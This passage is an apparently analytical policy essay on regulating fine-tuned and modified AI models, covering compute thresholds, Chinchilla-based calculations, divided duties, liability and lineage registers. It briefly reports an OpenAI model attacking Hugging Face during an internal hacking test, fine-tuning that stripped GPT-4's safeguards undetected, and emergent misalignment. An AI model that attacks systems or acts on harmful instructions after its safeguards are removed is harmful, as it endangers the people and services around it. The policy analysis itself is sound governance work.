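Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This would turn voluntary tests like OpenAI's into a duty. Some developers already have voluntary rules. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough.

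Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its closed-model business, which Amodei denies. Companies on the other side also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Fireworks earns money by hosting them. Commercial interest is therefore a poor reason to dismiss either side.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a more substantial objection. It points out that the most instructive recent incident did not involve open weights. OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, during an internal test of hacking ability. This is good evidence that closed models can't be assumed safe, but Amodei's proposal covers closed models too. The incident also shows that testing dangerous abilities has its own risks, so a testing duty would need rules for containing the model during the test.

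A harder problem is that one country's testing rule may not cover every model its companies and criminals can download. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and hopes that China would cooperate, at least on biological weapons. Without that cooperation, an American rule could delay an American release while a modifier in the United States downloaded an untested model from abroad.

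## The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15 percent

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward the American threshold of 10^26 operations only if it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. This rule falls between counting all fine-tuning, which would cover trivial changes to a model, and counting none, which would let a developer leave out a large part of the training. Exceeding 15 percent would also trigger a report, modeled on the EU's two-week notification duty.

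The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15 percent was written for Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. It is still relevant in California because SB 53 counts compute used for "material modifications" but does not specify how large a modification must be to qualify as material.

### Why not count everything

Pistillo and Villalobos want to prevent a developer with a model below the threshold from training it further on general data and never reporting the much more capable model that results. They reject the simplest remedy, adding up all training as the EU does, because it would also count ordinary fine-tuning, such as training a model to follow instructions. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama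 models alone, too many for a regulator to track.

They claim that their rule would be fair, because it would treat equally capable models equally, and that it would not burden small organizations. They estimate that training with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so fine-tuning above the 15 percent mark would cost over $15 million.

The claim about burden is roughly right at the American threshold. To bring a smaller model over 10^26 operations, a modifier must add more than 15 percent of the original computation and enough to reach that total. The smallest addition that does both is 1.3 × 10^25 operations, made to a model trained with 8.7 × 10^25. It would cost about $9 million at the 2024 prices quoted earlier. At the EU's threshold, the smallest such addition would cost about $900,000. Both costs are falling, since Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar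 buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years.

One of Pistillo and Villalobos's supporting arguments is mistaken. They write that models of 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold under their rule, and that fewer than ten developers had trained models above that size. But adding 15 percent to such a model brings it only to 1.7 × 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold, fine-tuning would have to add 8.5 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the model's original compute.

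The proposal also doesn't specify whether a report is due when fine-tuning passes 15 percent of the original training compute but the total is still below 10^26 FLOP. If it is, the rule would cover hobbyists. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and fine-tuning it with 15 percent of that compute costs about $630. The rule makes sense only if the total must also exceed 10^26 FLOP.

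The claim about fairness is weaker. A company that trains a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations in one run has to report it. If one company uses 9.3 × 10^25 operations and another adds 1.2 × 10^25 by fine-tuning, the total is the same, but the addition does not count because it is only 13 percent of the original compute. This gap exists when the original model used between 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The corresponding gap in the EU is wider, beginning at three quarters of the threshold.

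### Where the 15 percent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos want to count fine-tuning once it gives a model new general capabilities. They look for the smallest detectable improvement in test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Their data come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model and a widely used scaling law based on more than 400 training runs.

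They estimate that the standard deviation of the loss in these data is about 1 percent. A fall of about 2 percent would therefore be a real improvement with 95 percent confidence. To convert this into compute, they use an exponent of 0.15:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144.

On this calculation, a developer needs 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15 percent.

The 2 percent figure is already doubtful, because the 1 percent variation presumably describes differences between separately trained models. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, and testing both on the same large body of text could reveal a much smaller difference.

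The larger problem is the exponent. In the Chinchilla law, part of the loss remains however much one trains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With the published constants, the loss for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849.

More training reduces only the last two terms. If a developer increases N and D together in the best proportion, these terms shrink roughly as compute to the power of −0.15. The exponent apparently comes from this relationship. Pistillo and Villalobos apply it to the whole loss, including the constant 1.6934, which more training cannot reduce.

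### What a 2 percent fall would take

The correct figure can be calculated from the same law, though Pistillo and Villalobos do not do so. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142, or about 1.921, so training can still reduce only about 12 percent of it.

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so only the last term can fall. Tripling the tokens to 4.2 trillion lowers that term to 0.104 and reduces the loss by 2 percent, to 1.883. The developer would therefore have to add about 200 percent of the original compute, not 14.4 percent. Changing the model's size as well would hardly help, because even the combination that needs the least compute takes about three times the original compute in total.

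The published constants are unreliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that other constants fit them much better. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, a 2 percent fall takes about 7.7 times the original compute if the model's size is fixed, or 5.1 times if the developer can enlarge it.

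The requirement is higher still for models trained on more data per parameter, as most now are. In the running example, company A trained a model with 50 billion active parameters on about 27 trillion tokens. Treated as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model, it would need about 25 times the original compute for a 2 percent fall in loss, based on the published constants. With the corrected constants, no amount of further data would be enough. Both results extrapolate far beyond the Chinchilla experiments, which used at most 500 billion tokens, but they show that a fixed percentage of compute corresponds poorly to a fixed improvement in loss.

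### Whether the law applies to fine-tuning at all

The Chinchilla law does not justify regulators ignoring fine-tuning until it reaches 200 percent, because the law describes what happens when a developer trains on more of the same kind of data. A modifier usually chooses different data to improve particular skills, and a model can become much better at programming while its average error on general text hardly changes or even rises.

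Pistillo and Villalobos themselves give evidence that fine-tuning can matter a great deal even below 15 percent of the original compute. Their examples include test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, one of them trained for mathematics, and all three used less than 10 percent. A footnote mentions UL2R, a training method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent.

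Research on reinforcement learning points the same way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how success on math problems grows with this kind of training. For a fixed model and set of problems, an S-shaped curve fit the results better than the power law used for pre-training:

share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^s),

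where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that brings half the gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. In their best recipe s was about 2. With that value, increasing C from half of M to twice M raises the share from 20 to 80 percent. Another fourfold increase, from 4M to 16M, raises it only from 94 to 99.6 percent. The same multiple of compute can therefore bring a large improvement or almost none.

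The maximum gain also depends on the method. In one experiment, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated maximum share of problems solved from 52 to 61 percent, a difference that no compute threshold would measure.

Khatri and colleagues left a scaling law combining pre-training and reinforcement learning to future work. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since proposed one in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same amount to the success rate, and that amount was larger for models pre-trained on more data. Under such a law, raising reinforcement-learning compute from 1 to 15 percent of the original compute brings more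 improvement than raising it from 15 to 100 percent, because the first is a 15-fold increase and the second is less than sevenfold.

This only slightly weakens Heim and Koessler's objection that there is no empirical basis for adding the two kinds of compute. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and even the extrapolations stopped at 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in math with a single 1-billion-parameter model. Their law also counts the two kinds of compute differently, so it does not support simply adding them.

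Another difficulty is that training can improve some abilities and weaken others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 math problems. Both models improved at math, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The team also extended the Qwen runs to nearly twice the compute. Curves fitted to the earlier results predicted the math scores well, but predicted the coding and planning scores less reliably.

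The Qwen run was also small. Its first 200 steps would have used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP even if every answer had reached the maximum length. That would be 15 percent of the original compute only if the base model had been trained on about 240 billion tokens, and developers now typically use trillions. Yet on BoxNet, a reasoning task outside the training data, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent. The share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent, though on several math benchmarks that share fell.

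Fine-tuning above the 15 percent mark may therefore not lower a model's loss by 2 percent, and many changes in what a model can do take less fine-tuning than that.

### The evidence for other fractions

The other limits in use have no better support. For each limit, the table shows the Chinchilla law's prediction of how much Chinchilla's loss would fall if a developer used that much extra compute to train the same model on more data.

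| Added compute | Where the fraction comes from | Predicted fall, published constants | Predicted fall, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Pistillo and Villalobos | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 25% | Withdrawn export rule, relative to the compute needed to match the best open model | 0.46% | 0.30% |
| 30% | SB 1047's fixed limit, for an original at 10^26 | 0.53% | 0.35% |
| 33% | EU guidelines | 0.58% | 0.38% |

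None is close to 2 percent. The Commission and the drafters of the export rule relied on judgment, but Pistillo and Villalobos at least published a calculation that others can check.

The proposal omits a better argument for 15 percent. The threshold is just above Heim and Koessler's 2024 maximum of 14 percent (excluding robotics), so it would have covered only unusually large modifications. That is a reasonable way to limit the number of reports, but the threshold has to change as practice changes. DeepSeek already reports using more than 10 percent for later training of DeepSeek-V3.2, and Cursor's Composer models are far above 15 percent.

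### What company B would need to know

In the larger version of the running example, company A uses 8 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2.4 × 10^25. B's addition is 30 percent of A's compute, so it counts, and the total of 1.04 × 10^26 is above the threshold. The rule would therefore cover B's model. Under the EU's one-third test, B's model in the smaller version of the example has no responsible provider.

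It is less clear who would report. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the loophole with a single developer that fine-tunes its own model, and they do not discuss what happens when developer B fine-tunes a model released by developer A. B is the natural choice, since A may not know that B's model exists.

B would need only a rough estimate of A's compute unless A's figure is close to one of two limits. B's addition is above 15 percent if A used less than 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the total is above the threshold if A used more than 7.6 × 10^25. Here A's figure is close to the lower limit, so B would need to know it to within about 5 percent. A modifier that starts from a model below the threshold and adds less than 1.3 × 10^25 operations would not have to report, however much compute the original used, so it would not need an estimate. This is an advantage over the EU rule, under which a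 modifier that cannot estimate the original compute faces a much stricter limit.

This advantage depends on counting only the modifier's own training. Pistillo and Villalobos want fine-tuning to count "in one instance or in the aggregate", but don't say whether the aggregate includes other companies' fine-tuning. Suppose three unrelated companies modify A's model in turn, each adding 8 × 10^24 operations for about $5.6 million.

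| Modifier | Total after its training | Its addition, relative to the version it started from | All additions so far, relative to A's original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.8 × 10^25 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9% | 20% |
| Third | 1.04 × 10^26 | 8% | 30% |

If each company counts only its own training, nobody reports, although the final model has used as much compute as B's. If the additions count together, the third company has to report. It would need compute figures from A and both earlier modifiers, but none of them had to publish those figures, and the downloaded weights do not include them.

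Counting everyone's additions together also brings back the problem the 15 percent rule was meant to solve. Anyone who fine-tuned the third company's version for an afternoon would have a model with more than 15 percent added compute and a total above 10^26, and would have to report it. To avoid this, the rule would need a separate minimum for the reporting company's own addition. Each company that publishes weights would also have to state the total compute used so far, so that the next company could add its own.

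## Proposals to divide duties between original and later developers

Most rules on fine-tuning require the company modifying a model to know how much compute the original developer used, but the original developer usually has no duty to disclose it. Two detailed proposals would instead give the original developer and the modifier different duties, according to what each can control. Two simpler ideas avoid adding up compute. One is to regulate large companies instead of models, and the other is to have the sellers of computing power report large training runs.

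### How modifiers raise risk

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, write that a modifier can make a model more dangerous by removing its safeguards or by making it more capable. Removing safeguards is cheap and can happen by accident. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of both open and closed models. In another, researchers used OpenAI's API to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the company's checks on the training data did not detect this.

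Williams and colleagues admit that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. The number of modifiers is large and growing. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organizations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Nearly all of them presumably do nothing dangerous, so a regulator that examined each one would waste most of its effort.

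Neither the original developer nor the modifier can judge the risk alone. The modifier may not know how the original developer trained the model or which safeguards the new training could disrupt, and the original developer cannot foresee everything that thousands of other people will do with the model.

### Where to place the duty

Placing duties directly on modifiers would let a regulator act against the company that made a dangerous change. A modifier might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the new version or report incidents. But some small firms would leave the market, others would ignore the rules, and the regulator would need far more staff to check them all.

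Placing duties on the original developer keeps the number of regulated companies small. Before release, the developer could test how dangerous fine-tuning might make its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It could also leave a safety margin for likely modifications, check who its customers are and watch what they train on. One of the paper's examples is to block any fine-tuning that uses more than 10 percent of the original compute, unless the developer does extra checks. However, a developer that fears blame may forbid useful modifications, or get around the rules by having a subsidiary do the training.

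Governments could also rely on liability law and voluntary guidance, which require no new regulator. Liability covers harms that legislators did not anticipate, but only after they occur, and victims rarely know enough about a model to prove that its developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and including modification in any duties that governments place on original developers. They say governments should then monitor whether modified models cause harm and be ready to regulate a few modifiers directly.

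Duties on original developers may achieve little once a model's weights are public, and Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. They argue that testing before release and clear published limits on safe modification could still help. The argument is convincing for testing, which has to happen before release anyway. Published limits will help honest modifiers but won't stop anyone who intends harm.

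### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

A good criterion would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to evade, and leave most modifiers alone. Williams and colleagues go through more than a dozen candidates and find drawbacks in all of them. These are some of the main ones:

| Criterion | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure; covers companies with resources | Says little about risk |
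| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; a modifier can stop just below the limit |
| Kind of training data, such as data on biological weapons | Targets the most worrying training | No clear line between dangerous and ordinary biology |
| Gain in capability | Tracks some risks well | Requires testing, and only after the modification |
| Compute of the original model | Larger models tend to be more capable | Ignores what the modifier did |

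Under one proposal, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks from high-risk fields, and the use of a lot of compute. A modifier that met these conditions would have to register and describe the modification. It would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

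Using compute as one warning sign among several is sensible, but requiring the original model to be regulated would exempt some of the largest modifications. If the rules covered only models above 10^25 FLOP, company A's model would be unregulated and company B would have no duties. Cursor would have none either, because Kimi K2.5 was probably below that threshold, even though Cursor probably took Composer 2 well above it.

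Williams and colleagues include the requirement because they want duties on modifiers to support existing rules rather than extend regulation to more models. But they acknowledge elsewhere that a modifier could make even a less advanced model unacceptably dangerous. A better test would also apply when the modified model is itself above the threshold and the modifier did a substantial part of the training.

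### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries regulate modifications. In the United States and the EU, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and must test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just the new part. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on things like weight, balance or structural strength, face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate. Under similar European and British rules for medicines, a company can make a small change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

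These examples show that regulators can require the modifier to prove that a change is safe. They also support sorting modifications by their effect rather than the work involved, since a cheap change to an aircraft's controls may matter more than an expensive new cabin.

The rules for modified aircraft and generic drugs do not show that the same system would work for AI. A company that modifies an aircraft starts from a design that a regulator has already approved, and engineers know how to measure weight and strength. Most AI models have no such approval, and tests of dangerous abilities are much less settled. The maker of a generic drug can show that it has the same active ingredient and strength as the original, but no short list of measurements establishes that two language models are equally safe. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring approval for major modifications only if original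 models need approval too.

### A test of compute and consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test for the EU that starts from the kinds of changes companies make. They rank these from light to heavy:

1. writing better prompts for an unmodified model;
2. changing settings, such as how random its answers are;
3. connecting it to a collection of documents that it can consult;
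4. combining such documents with standing instructions to make a custom chatbot;
5. fine-tuning;
6. distilling it into a new model.

The first four use no training compute, so they cannot cross a compute threshold. Most are harmless, but a standing instruction to produce hate speech is not. Hacker and Holweg treat distillation as creating a new model, which makes the company that does it a provider, however similar the student model is to its teacher.

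For the rest, they consider treating every fine-tuning as substantial unless tests show that it has not increased the risk. This would protect the public well but burden small firms that cannot run such tests. A compute limit alone is simple, but it misses small changes with large effects. They therefore combine the one-third limit with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier works out who could be affected by the new version and how. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the compute limit or the scan finds a major risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary.

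### One modification, step by step

Suppose company B sells software to drug laboratories. It trains A's model on laboratory procedures and records of failed experiments to help scientists find their mistakes. As before, A used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and B adds 2.4 × 10^24.

1. **Compare the compute.** B's addition is 30 percent of A's compute, below the one-third limit, so B is not a provider on this ground.
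2. **List what could go wrong.** The model could give bad advice that injures a technician, or repeat confidential records. It could also help someone with little training fix a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus.
3. **Rank the failures.** Help with the virus is the least likely but by far the most severe. B would also struggle to detect it if it published the weights.
4. **Test both versions.** B gives A's original and its own version the same tasks. If B's version is no better at correcting dangerous procedures, B has good evidence that it did not create the risk. If it is much better, the modification is substantial.
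5. **Assign the duties.** Because this risk could be systemic, B takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. If the scan had found only a serious risk to people's privacy, B would have had the lighter duties of an ordinary provider.

If B had used the same compute to train the model on customer-service conversations, the scan would probably have found nothing major. The test therefore distinguishes between two modifications that the one-third rule treats alike.

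Hacker and Holweg were writing about the Commission's draft of April 2025. They approved of its condition on total compute, under which B could have become a provider at the first step. The Commission later dropped that condition, so B's status depends on the scan.

The test is less predictable than a compute limit because Hacker and Holweg do not specify how serious a "major" risk must be. In one example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They conclude that the modification was substantial. By that standard, many companies that train on news would become providers. They also classify reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as generally substantial, although developers often use it to make a model safer. Applying their own definition, which depends on whether the risk has increased, would be more consistent.

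A more serious objection is that the modifier judges its own work and may not see the danger. Hacker and Holweg argue against automatically exempting small modifications, citing research on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. But this research also counts against their scan, because someone reading the training data might not expect the effect, which only tests would reveal.

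Supporters of dividing duties argue that fully testing every modification would cost small firms too much, and that liability gives firms a reason to be careful even when they are not providers. This argument is reasonable for ordinary harms but less convincing for a catastrophe, because a small firm could not pay for the damage and has less to lose than the public does.

### Dividing tests, documents and liability

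Hacker and Holweg call their wider scheme "federated compliance". The original developer tests its model on standard benchmarks and documents its behavior and known limits. The modifier repeats these tests on its own version, documents the changes and adds tests for the intended use. Any differences between the results show what the modification changed.

Hacker and Holweg would also replace the present choice between full provider duties and none. A company that makes a substantial modification would assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. One that makes a minor modification would only analyze the likely consequences and keep records. They suggest that the Commission adopt this through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, perhaps authorized by an amendment to the AI Act. The July 2026 amendment could have authorized this, but its main changes concerned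 other matters.

The same comparison would help courts decide who pays for harm. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is liable. If both models produce it, the original developer is liable. If the modification made an existing problem worse, both may be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer, but it is liable only for defects in the part it changed. Other harms, such as defamation, fall under national tort law, under which the victim usually has to prove fault.

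Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same in the Product Liability Directive as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would be simpler, but it would bring the weaknesses of the one-third rule into liability law. Under the Commission's guidelines, B is not a provider if it uses 30 percent of the original training compute. If courts followed the guidelines, someone injured by B's version could not sue B as a manufacturer and would have to prove fault under tort law. If courts used the consequence scan, B might count as a manufacturer.

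The comparison can also place too much blame on the modifier. If A's model refuses to answer a dangerous question and B's version answers it, only B is responsible under this test, even though the knowledge came from A's training. Hacker and Holweg allow for holding an original developer liable if it failed to guard against foreseeable alteration or misuse. This exception could become important for models with open weights, because someone will almost certainly remove the refusals.

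### Regulating large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. An earlier paper by Ball, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes two problems with regulating individual models. Thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly among the most advanced. And if developers start to adjust a model's weights constantly, it will be hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Composer, which Cursor can update several times a day, is already close to constant adjustment.

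Under such a law, A and B would not have to add their compute together. A large company would be responsible for all its AI work, including further training of other companies' models, while a small company would have no duties, whatever it trained.

That exemption also draws the main objection, because a small company can do dangerous things with a powerful open model. Ball's earlier paper suggests a partial answer, which is that model thresholds miss dangerous systems too. They can miss a very capable model that took little compute, while a rule based on company size misses any model from a small laboratory. A law could use company size to decide who must have a permanent safety program and some test of the model to cover exceptional cases.

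State legislators have reserved the strictest duties for companies with both a large model and high revenue, so a small company that trains an enormous model has only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea is closer to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that sorts developers into tiers partly by their spending.

### Reports from sellers of computing power

Companies that sell computing power know who rented their chips and for how long, even if the customer reports nothing to the government. Williams and colleagues leave these companies aside but refer to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), in which Heim and others examine them as intermediaries in AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes beyond reporting and suggests that governments let companies gather enough compute for the most advanced training only if they accept oversight.

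EU law requires suppliers of certain substances that can be used to make explosives to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues use these rules as a precedent for AI developers vetting the companies that modify their models. The precedent fits sellers of compute better, because they always have a customer to check, while a developer who publishes weights does not.

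The seller would easily notice B's training, because 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.2 million chip-hours at the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier. But as with the 2024 American proposal for cloud companies, the seller cannot see A's training, so it would have to ask B which model it started from. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's Distill-Qwen-32B would have taken only about 2,300 chip-hours, which would hardly stand out among a seller's other jobs. If a company trains on its own chips, no seller can report the training.

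*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a more general difficulty. Regulators could track the leading developers by their compute use because progress came mainly from ever larger pre-training runs, but this may be changing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* defends the use of compute, arguing that it places little burden on the industry because only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year. That is a good reason to have sellers report very large runs, but it does not extend to small modifications, since a reporting threshold low enough to catch those would cover a great many ordinary customers.

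### Missing developers and small firms

Neither Williams and colleagues nor Hacker and Holweg say much about cases where the original developer is abroad, anonymous or out of business. But such cases will often arise with open weights, which people can still copy and modify after the developer has disappeared. The table shows how each proposal would probably work in practice.

| Proposal | Information the parties need | If the original developer is abroad, unknown or defunct | Burden on a small modifier |
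|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The original developer's safety findings and warnings; incident reports from the modifier | The regulator may be unable to enforce the original developer's duties, and the modifier may get no warnings | None for most; registration and evidence about risk for a few |
| Hacker and Holweg | A copy of the original model and its test results | The modifier can still run the comparison if it has the weights, but may have to pay all the damages for a shared fault | A consequence scan and standard forms, plus full liability |
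| Company-based regulation | Nothing from the other developer | The modifier's duties do not change | None below the size limit |
| Reports by compute sellers | The customer's identity and usage, and the model it started from | The seller can still report the new training, but not the earlier compute | An identity check and a short declaration |

Guidance could have a harsher effect than the table suggests. Williams and colleagues would advise modifiers to use only models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports. A developer that no longer exists cannot accept reports, so a small firm that followed this advice would have to give up a model that might be safe. Letting the firm report incidents to a regulator would be better.

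None of these proposals includes a cost estimate in dollars. A few days of safety testing by a specialist could easily cost more than the computing for a small modification. Hacker and Holweg would therefore let small firms use templates and follow an established code of conduct. They would not reduce these firms' liability, because a victim's injury is the same whatever the size of the company that caused it.

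### A register of model lineage

Hacker and Holweg also propose two voluntary registers. In the first, original developers would deposit reference copies of their models, so that a court or modifier could later check whether a fault in a modified model was also in the original. The files take up gigabytes or terabytes, which is manageable. In the second, companies that modify models would record the main features of their versions.

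A new law could encourage deposits by presuming that an original developer was at fault if it had not deposited its model. The developer could rebut the presumption with documents or by showing its evidence confidentially to a neutral third party. The presumption would have little effect on a developer that is anonymous or bankrupt. But a copy deposited before a developer went out of business would remain useful afterward, especially for closed models, which modifiers cannot otherwise keep a copy of.

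Williams and colleagues find a similar idea in EU food law, which requires every business to know where it got a product and to whom it supplied it. A modifier can easily meet the first requirement, since it nearly always knows which model it started from, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot meet the second because it doesn't know who downloads the weights. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require modifiers to record the original model and their changes to it.

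For compute thresholds, each entry would also need to list the exact version the modifier started from, the compute it added, the total so far, and any teacher models whose outputs it used. In the earlier example of three companies that modify A's model in turn, the third could then look up the total instead of asking A and the two companies before it. The regulator could keep commercially sensitive entries confidential. Even with a confidential entry, it would have learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5 without relying on a customer who intercepted Cursor's traffic.

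A voluntary register would work badly for this purpose. If one company in the chain does not report its training compute, every later total is too low, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to register. A compulsory register would need a compute threshold, or it would fill up with tens of thousands of hobbyists' models. That threshold would have to apply to the compute each modifier adds and be low enough that a series of unregistered changes could not add up to much.
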